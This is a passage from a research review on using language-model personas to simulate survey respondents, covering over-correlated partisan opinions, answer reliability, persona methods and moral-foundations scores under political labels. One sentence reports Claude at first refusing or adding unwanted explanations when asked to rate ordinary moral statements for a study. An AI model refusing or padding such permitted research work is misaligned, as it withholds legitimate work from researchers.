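Researchers who want more variety usually raise the *temperature*, a setting that evens out a model's probabilities before it picks an answer. At a temperature of 2, for example, a 60–40 split becomes about 55–45. They may also tell the model that real people hold mixed views, or give each persona a life story. Bang and colleagues tried all three methods, and on Qwen the correlations between domains fell to about the level seen in humans.

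They fell because the personas had become erratic. The researchers measured test–retest reliability, the correlation between two answers by the same respondent to the same question. For a simulated person, this is the share of the variation in answers that lies between personas:

reliability = variance between personas / (variance between personas + average variance within a persona)

On Qwen, personas built with the usual remedies were only 33 to 59 percent as reliable as real people. Real people switched sides of the midpoint on 8.1 percent of questions over ten days, while these personas switched on 14.9 to 18.1 percent. A pollster who surveyed the personas twice would mistake this inconsistency for a large shift in opinion.

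The researchers then made the personas answer more consistently by *sharpening* their probabilities, which is the reverse of raising the temperature. The next table shows the results for Qwen's answers on the online panel, again with the human level as 1. In both conditions, the researchers first adjusted the answers so that each party's totals matched real partisans' totals.

| Persona | Correlation between domains | Reliability | Correlation after sharpening | Reliability after sharpening |
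|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic profile only | 1.21 | .52 | 1.66 | .94 |
| Told that people hold mixed views | 1.06 | .44 | 1.59 | .93 |
| First-person backstory | .86 | .33 | 1.86 | .95 |
| Life story | 1.02 | .43 | 1.65 | .99 |

The first-person backstory went from the lowest correlation to the highest. Random answers had hidden that its personas were no more independent of their party than the others were. The remedies did less to begin with on Gemma, whose probabilities are more concentrated. A higher temperature lowered its correlation only from 2.03 to 1.92 times the human level. On every model and survey, the instruction about mixed views left members of the same party more alike than the plain profile did.

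### Correcting a correlation for unreliable answers

These results suggest an objection to the original finding. Noise lowers correlations in people's answers too, as the dispute between Converse and Achen showed. If models answer with less noise than people, their opinions could look more tightly connected even if the underlying connections were the same.

There is a standard way to check, which psychologists call the correction for attenuation. It divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

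corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of question 1 × reliability of question 2)

Suppose that people's answers to two questions correlate at .17, and that the questions have reliabilities of .60 and .80. Dividing .17 by the square root of the product of the reliabilities (about .69) gives about .25, an estimate of how strongly the two opinions would correlate if nobody's answers contained random error.

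If all questions are about equally reliable, the correction is to divide a model's excess correlation, relative to people, by its relative reliability. Bang and colleagues don't make this calculation, but they report the figures needed for it. In the table below, the first two columns of numbers are theirs, and the last is the result of this division. The figures for Qwen and Gemma come from answers that the researchers had adjusted to match the public's overall totals, while those for GPT come from unadjusted answers.

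| | Correlation relative to people | Reliability relative to people | Corrected ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, online panel | 1.54 | .62 | 2.5 |
| Qwen, General Social Survey | 1.43 | .62 | 2.3 |
| Qwen, spending survey | 1.41 | .67 | 2.1 |
| Gemma, online panel | 2.43 | 1.09 | 2.2 |
| Gemma, General Social Survey | 2.04 | 1.19 | 1.7 |
| Gemma, spending survey | 1.74 | 1.10 | 1.6 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol, online panel | 4.65 | 1.38 | 3.4 |

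Noise in people's answers explains part of why Gemma's and GPT's opinions are more correlated than people's, but after correcting for it, GPT's are still more than three times as correlated. Qwen's answers are noisier than people's, so the correction makes its gap with people larger. The average reliability of answers in the online panel was .65 to .75, depending on how strongly respondents identified with a party. It would have to be about .2 for noise to explain all of the gap between GPT and people.

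Some people really change their minds between two surveys, which makes them look less reliable than they are. This makes the correction for people too large, so the table would understate the models' excess. People may also remember what they said ten days earlier, which would have the opposite effect, though hardly enough to bring reliability down to .2. The formula also assumes that the random errors on two questions are unrelated. This holds for Qwen and Gemma because the researchers drew each answer separately, but GPT's errors may have carried over from one answer to the next within a reply, so its ratio is the least certain.

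### Whether naming the party causes the excess

Another objection is that the prompt contains little besides the respondent's party and ideology, so a model could hardly avoid basing its answers on party.

Bang and colleagues tested how much correlation a party label should produce. A program without a language model drew each answer at random from the real answers of the persona's party. On the online panel, its correlations between domains averaged 49% of the human level, so a respondent who follows only the party's actual distribution of opinion is less constrained than a real person. Part of that 49% is chance, because correlations in a small sample are rarely exactly zero and taking absolute values stops positive and negative ones from cancelling out. When the program ignored party, the figure was still 37%. Models are therefore over-constrained because they treat the parties as more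 uniform and further apart than they are, not because the label forces them to be.

The objection is still right that the party label matters, since the excess disappeared with Anthology, a method the researchers tested that leaves the label out. They had each open model write 400 short autobiographies of randomly chosen American adults, asked the model to fill in a demographic questionnaire as each character, and matched the characters to real respondents. The model then answered the survey from the autobiography alone. On the online panel, with answers adjusted to the public's overall totals, correlations between domains were .55 of the human level for Qwen and .62 for Gemma, with relative reliabilities of .52 and .57. Dividing the correlations by the reliabilities, as before, gives 1.06 and 1.09. The true figures are probably lower, because chance accounts for much of such low correlations.

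On the other two surveys, however, the autobiographies didn't produce a realistic public. The gap between characters matched to Democrats and those matched to Republicans was at most about half the human gap, and people who differ little politically will show weak political correlations. The comparison still narrows the finding. Bang and colleagues have shown that models exaggerate when they portray labelled partisans, but it remains open whether they would do the same for people whose strong views the prompt conveys in some other way.

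### Giving each persona its own stable disagreements

Since random variation within a persona doesn't help, Bang and colleagues added lasting differences between personas. They call the method Latent-Predisposition Personas, and it has five steps:

1. **Political engagement.** A random draw makes 25 percent of the personas highly engaged, 35 percent moderately engaged and 40 percent barely engaged. The prompt states the level in a sentence, such as "You rarely follow politics."
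2. **Values.** The persona gets a random rating of how important each of six values is to it, such as tradition, security and achievement. These cut across party lines and give opinions a non-political reason to go together.
3. **Deviations from the party line.** For each issue domain, another random draw decides whether the persona is more liberal or more conservative than people who share its general politics. Highly engaged personas get no deviations. Moderately engaged ones follow the party line in about 48 percent of domains, and barely engaged ones in 19 percent.
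4. **Sharpening.** The researchers raise each answer probability to a power of about 6.7 and rescale, which turns a 60–40 split into about 94–6. The persona now gives nearly the same answers each time.
5. **Calibration.** They shift the answers so that the totals match those of real people, either overall or within each party. If 30 percent of simulated answers are "strongly agree" but only 10 percent of real ones are, two thirds of every persona's probability for that answer moves to milder answers. This corrects the totals and preserves the order of the personas from most to least supportive.

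One of the resulting personas is a strong Democrat who rarely follows politics, is somewhat more conservative than similar people on climate, and noticeably more liberal on regulating banks. The third step follows Converse's account of who has constraint, but not his view that the rest answer at random, because barely engaged personas hold unusual opinions and keep them. The human data give this some support, since independents in the online panel had a reliability of .75 and strong partisans only .65. However, the surveys didn't measure interest in politics, and strength of partisanship is only a rough substitute.

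With Qwen and the online panel, the correlation between domains was 1.10 times the human level, and reliability was 95 percent of the human level. The researchers also measured how far the whole table of correlations was from the human one. When they held reliability at 90 percent of the human level, the error was 1.65 for the new method and 2.15 for the best alternative, compared with 1.10 between two groups of real people. At that reliability, the new method had the lowest error in all six combinations of open model and survey, though its lead was small with Gemma on the spending survey.

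The method works only for issues that the prompt mentions. When the researchers stated deviations on three of the five domains, the other two remained about as strongly correlated with everything else as they were with the plain profile (1.53 times the human level, against 1.55). Qwen did not make a persona less orthodox on taxes when the prompt said that it disagreed with its party on climate, banking and infrastructure. GPT-6.1-Sol applied a deviation to every question in the domain, which made correlations *within* domains about twice the human level. For GPT, the new method had a lower error than the plain profile when the researchers matched only the overall totals (2.47 against 3.91), but a higher error when they also matched the totals within each party (2.22 against 1.91).

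Much of the realism also comes from the researchers' random numbers rather than from the model. In one check, they left the deviations out of the prompt and added them directly to the plain profile's answer probabilities. On Qwen, this worked nearly as well as the full method (an error of 1.74, compared with 1.65 for the full method and 2.51 for the plain profile). On Gemma, it barely improved on the plain profile (2.46, compared with 2.51, while the full method reached 1.70), so Gemma contributed to the realism by turning the stated deviations into sensible answers. Because the deviations are random, neither result shows that the models can predict which Democrats oppose climate policy. Bang and colleagues say that the deviations match the public as a whole and not individual respondents.

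Their simulated respondents also overreact to persuasion. In an experiment, news-style messages about crime, terrorism, health care or the economy moved real people's opinions on the subject by .10 standard deviations. The messages moved the opinions of Qwen's plain personas by .64 and those of the improved personas by .39 to .48. Anyone testing a campaign message on these personas would greatly overestimate its effect.

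### The same excess in answers about work

Models also produce over-coherent answers when neither the questions nor the persona is political. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) used a survey of 263 Lithuanian employees about their performance, engagement at work and attitudes to change at their organization. The survey's 68 questions form 12 subscales, each meant to measure something distinct, such as how well people do their assigned tasks and how much they help beyond them. The researchers gave 37 models the profiles of 100 of these employees, including age, education, position and sector but no party or ideology.

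They used a ratio called HTMT to check whether the subscales stayed distinct. It divides the average correlation between questions from two different subscales by the average correlation between questions from the same subscale. A value above .85 suggests that the two subscales measure nearly the same thing. A third of the pairs exceeded this limit among the employees, compared with an average of 67 percent among the models. Only one model, Qwen 3.5 397B, matched the employees' rate. The objection about less noisy answers is weak here because random noise lowers both kinds of correlation and so largely cancels out of the ratio.

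This objection is stronger against the raw correlations. In a follow-up with 47 text-generating models, *Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) found a median average correlation of .36 between questions, compared with .22 for the employees. If the models' answers contained no noise and people's answers to single questions had a reliability of .61, the correction above would close that gap, since .22 divided by .61 is .36. That reliability is not far below the political panel's. In the first audit, the models' scores on the work scales had a median test–retest reliability of .87, compared with a published figure of .78 for people.

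In the follow-up, the best single weighted sum of the answers accounted for a median of 49 percent of the variance in the models and 28 percent in the employees. Questions from the same subscale still correlated more strongly with each other than with questions from other subscales, by about the same margin in the models (.17) as in people (.16). The models seem to keep the distinctions between subscales but add a general tendency for some personas to answer everything more favorably than others. Not every model showed the excess correlation. GPT-6 Luna's average correlation was .24, close to the .25 for the 100 employees whose profiles it received.

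Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė suggest two possible causes, neither of which they tested. A model may reduce a detailed profile to one trait, such as "hardworking", and apply it to every question, or it may choose a point on the answer scale early in a reply and keep reusing it. The follow-up provides some evidence for the first cause, from 14 newer models that return a probability for every possible answer instead of text. These models handle each question largely separately, so they have less opportunity to reuse an answer, yet a single direction accounted for even more of the variance in their average answers (52 to 85 percent). Simulated partisans' political views may therefore come as a bundle partly because of a general tendency to base a persona's answers on one trait, in this case party.

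### Economic and social positions

A correlation averaged over many issues can't show whether personas combine left-wing economics with conservative social views as people do. In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025), Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues had seven open models from 2023 and 2024 take the Political Compass Test as 200,000 invented characters, such as a French filmmaker interested in cultural diplomacy. They added no political labels to the descriptions. If the economic and social scores always moved together, the characters would fall along a line from the libertarian left to the authoritarian right, leaving the other two quadrants nearly empty.

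The larger models' characters also reached the libertarian-right and authoritarian-left quadrants. Llama-3.1-70B's characters covered 62 percent of the libertarian-left quadrant and 50 percent of the authoritarian-right one, but also 42 percent of the libertarian right and 38 percent of the authoritarian left. Qwen2.5-7B's characters covered much less: 29 percent of the libertarian left, 13 percent of the libertarian right and no more than 6 percent of either authoritarian quadrant. A model like Llama can evidently produce mixed views, but coverage doesn't measure how often it does so, only how much of the space its characters reach. Most characters were on the libertarian left for every model, and a small number of unusual ones could fill much of the rest.

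The researchers then added a label to every character. With "right-authoritarian", all seven models moved right on economics and towards authority on social questions. Llama-3.1-70B moved by 4.7 and 7.2 points on scales that run from −10 to 10. With "left-libertarian", all seven became more libertarian socially, but three of the four smaller models moved right on economics, Qwen2.5-7B by 2.8 points. This is possibly because "libertarian" usually means support for free markets in American politics, and the smaller models may have responded more to that word than to "left". Whatever the reason, their economic and social answers didn't move as a fixed package. The larger models moved left on economics as intended, but each label names a position on both scales, so this can't show whether a change on one would cause a change on the other. Labels such as "left-authoritarian" would have tested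 that better.

Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues (2026), in *Political Plasticity*, used "left" and "right" labels instead. They wrote 200 yes-or-no questions, half on economic freedom (for example, whether the state should stop subsidizing the arts) and half on personal freedom (such as access to abortion). When they put the label in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation, most models changed few answers between the two labels. The exceptions were Gemma2:2b and the two small GPT-5 models, which shifted on both sets of questions, and Mistral:7b, which shifted mainly on personal freedom. Replacing the label with a list of positions on nine topics made little difference, and the other models that shifted did so mostly on personal freedom.

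Few-shot prompting had a different effect. When the researchers put four political questions in the user's message, already answered from the left or from the right, the larger and newer models shifted a lot, mainly on *economic* freedom. So which half of the questionnaire follows a political cue depends on how the model receives it. The study compares the two halves only as wholes, so it doesn't show whether, for example, answers on gun laws follow a label more closely than answers on taxes. Some of the shifts may also not be political. When Bianchi and colleagues reversed the questions, so that "yes" became the less liberal answer, most models moved in directions that their earlier answers wouldn't have predicted.

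## Giving a model a political identity and measuring its moral foundations

The personas in the previous section answered questions about policy. Researchers have used the same method to study moral views. They tell a model that it is liberal or conservative, ask it about moral statements that mostly don't mention politics, and check whether its foundation scores differ between the two identities as they do between human liberals and conservatives.

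### What a bundle predicts

The researcher gives the model the same moral items under three conditions: no persona, a liberal label and a conservative label. The researcher asks each item several times, each in a fresh conversation. Without the no-persona condition, the researcher can't tell whether the conservative label raised a score or the liberal label lowered it.

One number summarizes how far a respondent favors the individualizing foundations over the binding ones:

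gap = (care + fairness)/2 − (loyalty + authority + purity)/3

Human liberals have a large gap between their care and fairness scores and their lower loyalty, authority and purity scores, and human conservatives have a small one. If a model's politics and morals form a bundle, the conservative label should raise its loyalty, authority and purity scores and narrow the gap, and the liberal label should do the reverse. The changes should also be about as large as the differences between human liberals and conservatives. In the human data that Smith-Vaniz and colleagues use, the conservatives' gap is 1.33 points smaller than the liberals' on a six-point scale. Slightly more than half of this difference comes from conservatives' higher loyalty, authority and purity scores, and the rest from their lower care and fairness scores.

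Most studies report how far a model's scores are from those of a human group, which mixes two kinds of error. A model may be far from human conservatives because it weighs the foundations differently, or because it agrees more with everything. Only the first is evidence against a bundle. To separate them, a researcher can average the five differences between the model's foundation scores and the group's. The average is the error in *level*, and the variation around it is the error in *shape*.

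### Early results from GPT-3

*Moral Mimicry* (Simmons, 2022) tested OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and Meta's OPT. Each prompt described a situation, gave the model a liberal or conservative identity, and labeled the behavior moral or immoral. Instead of answering a questionnaire, the model wrote about 50 words justifying that verdict. Each model received 12,000 prompts, one for each combination of 3,000 situations, two identities and two verdicts.

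Simmons scored the justifications with three published word lists and calculated each foundation's share of the moral vocabulary. Five foundations, four models and three lists give 60 comparisons between liberal and conservative texts. In 49 of them, the difference was in the predicted direction, with more care and fairness words under the liberal identity and more loyalty, authority and purity words under the conservative one. The other 11 differences were all smaller than one percentage point. The effect grew with model size in the OPT family, which ranged from 350 million to 30 billion parameters, and less clearly within GPT-3.

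These 49 results are much weaker evidence than 49 separate confirmations, because the three lists score the same texts and the five shares always add up to 100 percent. One share can rise only if another falls. If a text has three care words and one authority word, care's share is 75 percent. Adding two authority words would lower it to 50 percent, although the text would mention care as often as before. Simmons's results are good evidence that a political label shifts the balance of a model's moral vocabulary in the expected direction, but they can't show which foundations the model mentioned more or less often.

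Abdulhai, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, gave the MFQ itself to four versions of GPT-3 and to Google's PaLM. They asked each question 50 times and kept the most common answer. They then added up the absolute differences between the model's five scores and the average scores of human groups, so 0 would be a perfect match. The human data came from 1,613 anonymous internet users, 7,226 Americans and 478 South Korean students. For the political labels, they concentrated on a version of GPT-3 called DaVinci2, with these results:

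| Human sample | Distance from liberals, no label | Distance from liberals, liberal label | Distance from conservatives, no label | Distance from conservatives, conservative label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous users | 4.03 | 2.53 | 1.23 | 2.44 |
| Americans | 4.83 | 2.60 | 2.57 | 2.90 |
| South Koreans | 3.53 | 1.63 | 2.57 | 2.97 |

In all three samples, the liberal label moved the model closer to human liberals, and the conservative label moved it further from human conservatives. With no label, the model was already much closer to conservatives than to liberals, so the conservative label had less room to improve the match. With the matching label, the model was about as far from the anonymous liberals (2.53) as from the anonymous conservatives (2.44).

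Abdulhai and colleagues attribute the conservative label's poor result to fairness, which the model with that label weighted less than human conservatives do. They suggest that GPT-3 had learned a caricature of conservatism. A second experiment is consistent with this. When a charity worker asked for a donation to Save the Children, the model gave an average of $93 with no label, $96 with the liberal label and $24 with the conservative label, under which it usually refused to give anything. The researchers cite evidence that American conservatives give more to charity than liberals do.

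In *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023) let GPT-3.5 choose its own political label before it answered moral questions. Over about 1,000 runs, it called itself conservative 99.6 percent of the time. When the researchers reversed the order of the answer options, it called itself liberal 99.3 percent of the time. Its moral answers leaned right in both cases, so its stated politics could flip without a matching change in its moral scores. This is weak evidence about assigned identities, though, because the model evidently chose its label based on the label's position in the list.

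### Labels and biographies in newer models

Smith-Vaniz and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek's chat model and Wizard-Vicuna-30B-Uncensored, an open model without extensive safety training. The models rated their agreement with moral statements from the 2009 study by Graham, Haidt and Nosek. One care item describes outrage at seeing a mother slap her child, and one authority item describes a soldier obeying orders he disagrees with. Claude at first refused or added unwanted explanations, so the researchers revised the prompt until it complied.

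Besides the usual three conditions, the researchers wrote 28 short biographies based on Pew Research Center data about which groups of Americans lean left or right. Fourteen describe people meant to be typical liberals, such as a 35-year-old atheist urban planner in Seattle. The other 14 describe people meant to be typical conservatives, such as a 61-year-old Protestant who owns a hardware store in small-town Iowa.

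The paper reports differences between pairs of conditions, pooled over the four models. The table below adds and subtracts these differences to put every condition on one scale. Human liberals are at 0 on each foundation, so a score of +1 is one point higher than theirs. A few of the paper's printed signs contradict its other figures, so the table uses the signs that make the figures add up. For example, the paper puts the conservative label's purity score below that of human conservatives, but it should be above.

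| | Human conservatives | No persona | Liberal label | Conservative label | Liberal biographies | Conservative biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | −.55 | +.18 | +.22 | +.24 | +.29 | +.01 |
| Fairness | −.67 | +.29 | +.09 | −.05 | −.07 | −.39 |
| Loyalty | +.29 | +.95 | +.20 | +1.08 | −.16 | +1.42 |
| Authority | +.82 | +1.30 | −.29 | +1.26 | −.54 | +2.20 |
| Purity | +1.04 | +1.70 | +.03 | +1.53 | −.15 | +2.42 |

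With the liberal label, the models scored within .3 points of human liberals on every foundation. With the conservative label, they scored .44 to .80 points above human conservatives on all five. The conservative label changed the models' scores very little compared with no persona. It significantly lowered fairness, by .34 points, and moved the other four scores by .16 or less. The liberal label lowered loyalty by .76, authority by 1.59 and purity by 1.67.

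The conservative label didn't raise the binding scores above the models' defaults, so by that comparison it fails the bundle's main prediction. But the default scores were already so high that there was little reason to expect a rise. Comparing the two labels with each other avoids this problem, so the next table subtracts the liberal score from the conservative one for people, the labels and the biographies.

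| Conservative minus liberal | People | Labels | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | −.55 | +.03 | −.28 |
| Fairness | −.67 | −.14 | −.32 |
| Loyalty | +.29 | +.89 | +1.58 |
| Authority | +.82 | +1.55 | +2.74 |
| Purity | +1.04 | +1.50 | +2.57 |
| Narrowing of the gap | 1.33 | 1.37 | 2.60 |

The labels narrowed the gap between individualizing and binding foundations by almost exactly as much as in people, but in a different way. Human conservatives score lower than liberals on care and fairness. In the models, care didn't change and fairness changed by about a fifth of the human difference, while the differences in the binding foundations were 1.4 to 3.1 times as large as in people. So the models' politics are tied to their morals only in the binding foundations, and more strongly there than in people. Bang and colleagues found a similar exaggeration of party differences in policy opinions.

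With the biographies, the gap narrowed about twice as much as it does in people. The conservative characters scored 1.38 points above human conservatives on both purity (2.3 standard deviations) and authority (2.6 standard deviations). No human group in the comparison scored nearly as high.

It isn't clear that politics caused this. All 14 liberal characters are non-religious, and 12 of the 14 conservative ones are Protestant or Catholic or work for a church. One of the purity statements in the full MFQ calls chastity an important virtue, and a model could easily answer it differently for a Catholic and an atheist without inferring how either votes. The liberal characters are also mostly young, educated and doing well, while the conservative ones are mostly older and short of money. The paper also doesn't make clear whether the models received a political label along with each biography.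 The biographies contain no such label, but one research question describes them as an addition to a political identity.

On political issues, *Framing the Narrative* (2026) found that a user's stated ideology affected a model's position much more than race, gender, age or education did. That list doesn't include religion, so the finding doesn't conflict with the large effect of Smith-Vaniz and colleagues' biographies. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that the binding scores can also move together under general personas. One persona raised authority and purity, and another lowered most foundations, especially loyalty, authority and purity. The paper picked these personas as striking examples, so they don't show how often this happens.

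### Why the conservative label fits worse

Separating level from shape changes how the results of Smith-Vaniz and colleagues look. Models given the conservative label scored higher than human conservatives by .80 on care, .63 on fairness, .80 on loyalty, .44 on authority and .49 on purity. The error in level is the average of these five differences, .63. The error in shape is their average distance from .63, which is .13. The table gives the same calculation for every condition.

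| Comparison | Error in level | Error in shape |
|---|---|---|
| No persona and human liberals | +.88 | .52 |
| No persona and human conservatives | +.70 | .12 |
| Liberal label and human liberals | +.05 | .14 |
| Conservative label and human conservatives | +.63 | .13 |
| Liberal biographies and human liberals | −.13 | .19 |
| Conservative biographies and human conservatives | +.95 | .42 |

The two labels produce the right shape about equally well. They differ almost entirely in level, because the models agreed with too many statements when they answered as conservatives. With the conservative biographies, the shape is wrong as well as the level, so the labels and the biographies seem to fail for different reasons.

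The level of the model scores is in some doubt because Smith-Vaniz and colleagues describe a scale from 1 to 6, but their prompt asks the models for a number from 0 to 5. If they didn't convert the answers, every model score should be one point higher relative to people, and scores under the liberal label would no longer match those of human liberals. A constant shift doesn't affect the errors in shape or the differences between conditions, so those results are safer.

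Smith-Vaniz and colleagues found that without a persona, the models agreed more than people did with statements from every foundation. They couldn't tell whether this was a general habit or a result of their prompt. Every statement supports some foundation, so a model that tends to agree will score high on all five. With a liberal label, the model rejects statements about obedience and chastity, and its binding scores fall. A conservative label doesn't make it reject those statements, or the ones about suffering and fairness, so all its scores stay high. This explains most of the results with labels. A researcher could easily test it by adding statements in which agreement means *rejecting* a foundation, for instance that children should question authority, but none of these studies did so.

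*Stereotype.* Exaggerated stereotypes explain the results with biographies better than the results with labels. The conservative biographies raised loyalty, authority and purity well above the default and lowered fairness. These shifts were in the same direction as the difference between human liberals and conservatives, but much too large. The evidence from the labels is mixed. The differences in loyalty, authority and purity were too large, as a stereotype would predict, but the models didn't portray conservatives as indifferent to harm or unfairness. GPT-3 did give fairness too little weight when answering as a conservative, so newer models may have a different stereotype or be less likely to express it.

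Safety training could stop a model from scoring low on care and fairness in any role, because developers train models to avoid harmful and unfair answers. The care scores support this, since no label or biography changed them significantly from the default. But DaVinci2 showed the same liberal–conservative asymmetry, and Abdulhai and colleagues distinguish it from its successor, DaVinci3, which OpenAI is believed to have trained on human feedback. The asymmetry therefore doesn't require that kind of safety training. Comparing the uncensored Vicuna model with the other three would have been a better test, but Smith-Vaniz and colleagues pooled the results from all four.

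*Outdated human data.* The human answers date from 2009 or earlier. The small number of conservatives in that volunteer sample can't explain the misfit, because with 500 people and a standard deviation of about 1 point, the average would have a standard error of less than .05. The age of the data might matter more, since American conservatism has changed since 2009. But the misfit would disappear only if today's conservatives agreed .44 to .80 points more than those of 2009 with statements about all five foundations, while liberals hardly changed, which seems unlikely. New data could still change the size of the human differences, and therefore the estimate of how much the models exaggerate them.

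### The same test on open models

In *Political Bias in LLMs*, Münker (2024) gave the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ) to 12 open-weight models. Each model completed it 50 times in each of four conditions: with no persona, and as a "politically and ethically" liberal, moderate or conservative person. This produced 2,400 questionnaires. The models answered each question separately.

Münker reports that repeated answers varied a good deal, and more with personas than without. The average variance was .15 with no persona, .18 for liberals, .24 for conservatives and .37 for moderates. On a scale from 0 to 5, a variance of .24 is a standard deviation of about half a point, which is noticeable but not large. The averages depend heavily on a few models. Qwen 72B had a variance of 1.12 as a moderate, and without it the moderate average would be .25. Llama 3 70B answered more consistently as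 a conservative (.06) than with no persona (.12), so the results don't show that models in general can't keep up a conservative persona. Münker also points out that real people's answers vary and that nobody has established how much variation a realistic persona should have.

The poor fit of conservative personas is better supported. Averaged over the models and the same three human samples that Abdulhai and colleagues used, liberal personas were .67 points per foundation from human liberals, and conservative personas .97 from human conservatives. The difference appears in all three samples:

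| Human sample | Liberal personas and human liberals | Conservative personas and human conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous users | .46 | .85 |
| Americans | .78 | .95 |
| South Koreans | .76 | 1.12 |

For most models, the moderate persona matched human conservatives better than the conservative persona did. Qwen 72B, for example, was a distance of .48 from the anonymous conservatives when it answered as a moderate and 1.20 when it answered as a conservative. But some models' conservative personas matched well. Gemma 7B's was only .18 from the anonymous conservatives, and Llama 2 70B's was closer to American conservatives (.25) than its liberal persona was to American liberals (.45). Larger models were not consistently better.

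Münker interprets the results as a left-leaning bias and says that models were closer to liberals than to conservatives in every combination of model and persona. The paper's table contradicts that second claim, because the conservative personas were nearly always closer to conservatives than to liberals. The models did distinguish the two identities, but they shifted their answers by the wrong amount.

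The same table gives a hint that the error was again in the overall level of the scores. For eight of the 12 models, the conservative persona is exactly .72 further from American liberals than from American conservatives, even though the distances themselves vary widely, from .89 to 1.50 for conservatives. The difference would be identical if the personas' scores lay beyond both human averages on every foundation, because switching from one human group to the other would then change the distance by a fixed amount. The table doesn't show whether the scores were too high or too low, but too high is more likely, given how readily other models agreed with such statements. The example prompt may also have contributed. It lists six possible answers from 0 to 5 but then tells the model to reply with a number from 1 to 5, which leaves out "strongly disagree".

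### Conservative morals by default, liberal policies by default

Without a persona, most models lean left on policy questions, as Aldahoul and colleagues found with American survey questions. *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates* (2026) also notes that political tests often place commercial models on the libertarian left. But models' default scores on moral questionnaires mostly don't look liberal, though they should if a model's politics and morals came as a bundle.

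Abdulhai and colleagues found that most of their models gave default answers closest to those of conservatives. Smith-Vaniz and colleagues found no consistent lean towards either side and concluded that the default answers matched neither human group. The answers did differ from both groups in overall level, but their pattern across the moral foundations was much closer to that of human conservatives (an error of .12) than to that of liberals (.52). The default answers also closely resembled those the models gave when given a conservative identity.

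Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that GPT-3's training data might have included completed questionnaires, mostly from conservatives. This seems doubtful, since liberals clearly outnumber conservatives in the best-known sample. They also suggest that training on human feedback may have corrected a conservative lean in DaVinci3, whose default answers were closest to those of South Korean moderates. But when compared with the anonymous users, DaVinci3's answers were still closer to those of conservatives (distance 2.77) than to those of liberals (4.03).

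The models' tendency to agree is a simpler explanation. A respondent who chose "moderately agree" for every statement would get the same score on all five foundations, so the gap between individualizing and binding foundations would be zero. Since conservatives have the smallest gap among people, this respondent would look more like a conservative than a liberal, whatever their views. Policy surveys with balanced wording largely cancel this effect, but the MFQ doesn't, because agreeing always raises a score.

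If this is right, the conflict between a model's default morals and its default politics comes mostly from the questionnaire, and the same models should look liberal on a different moral test. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) offers some evidence for this. Kirgis asked 21 models with no persona to rate how wrong various short scenarios were. On average, the models judged violations of care and fairness more harshly than Americans did, and violations of loyalty, authority and purity less harshly. Smith-Vaniz and colleagues also tested one of these models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, but neither study reports that model's scores separately in its main comparison with people.

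## Checking the link between morals and politics by other routes

If a political label changes a model's moral scores, that may only show that the model knows the stereotype. Anyone who has read about American politics could fill in the MFQ as a conservative would, whatever their own views, and a model trained on the same material could too. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) calls this possibility superficial "moral mimicry", rather than moral concepts with some internal structure. If mimicry explains the results with labels, they show what the model has learned about people but little about how its own answers fit together.

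### Assigning moral values and measuring politics

Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2026) reversed the direction of the test in *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates* by giving 12 models a moral outlook but no political identity. Nine were small open models and three were from OpenAI, including GPT-5.2. To make a model endorse loyalty, for example, the prompt listed the six loyalty items of the MFQ with positive answers, presented as the model's own. It then asked for the model's opinion on a statement from the Political Compass Test. To make the model reject loyalty, the prompt gave the opposite answers.

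The table shows the average scores for both versions and the shift from rejecting to endorsing. Positive scores are right-wing on the economic scale and authoritarian on the social one.

| | Economic, rejecting | Economic, endorsing | Economic shift | Social, rejecting | Social, endorsing | Social shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 1.0 | −4.8 | −5.8 | −0.3 | −4.0 | −3.7 |
| Fairness | 1.3 | −5.3 | −6.5 | −0.4 | −4.3 | −3.9 |
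| Loyalty | −3.6 | −1.8 | +1.8 | −4.2 | +1.2 | +5.4 |
| Authority | −4.1 | −1.2 | +2.9 | −4.5 | +2.3 | +6.8 |
| Purity | −2.7 | −2.1 | +0.6 | −3.2 | +1.6 | +4.8 |

The directions match the human pattern. Care and fairness moved the models towards the libertarian left, and the binding foundations moved them towards the authoritarian right. But economic and social positions moved together only loosely. The economic shift was about 1.6 times the social shift for care and about an eighth of it for purity. If a single left–right dimension explained all of these effects, this ratio would be the same for every foundation. Models that endorsed authority became authoritarian on social questions and stayed slightly left of centre on economic ones.

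The economic and social scales diverged further when Yuan and colleagues used ten values from a different theory, by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. Endorsing stimulation, the taste for novelty and excitement, moved models to the right on economics (+1.3) and in a libertarian direction socially (−1.4). Endorsing self-direction moved them only on the social scale (−2.7, against 0.0 on economics).

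Some of the shift comes from the MFQ's overlap with political questions. Its items on men's and women's roles and on chastity closely resemble Political Compass Test items on homemaking as a mother's first duty and on sex outside marriage. But overlap can't explain all of it, because the social shift was even larger (8.6) in another version, where the prompt contained no MFQ items and only told the model that it strongly endorsed or rejected "the moral foundation of" loyalty. However, that wording may lead the model to draw on moral foundations theory itself, which is best known for its claims about liberals and conservatives.

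Small changes in wording can alter a model's answers to the Political Compass Test, as *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) notes. This matters less here than in a study of default positions, because a wording effect that is equal in both versions of the prompt doesn't change the shift between them.

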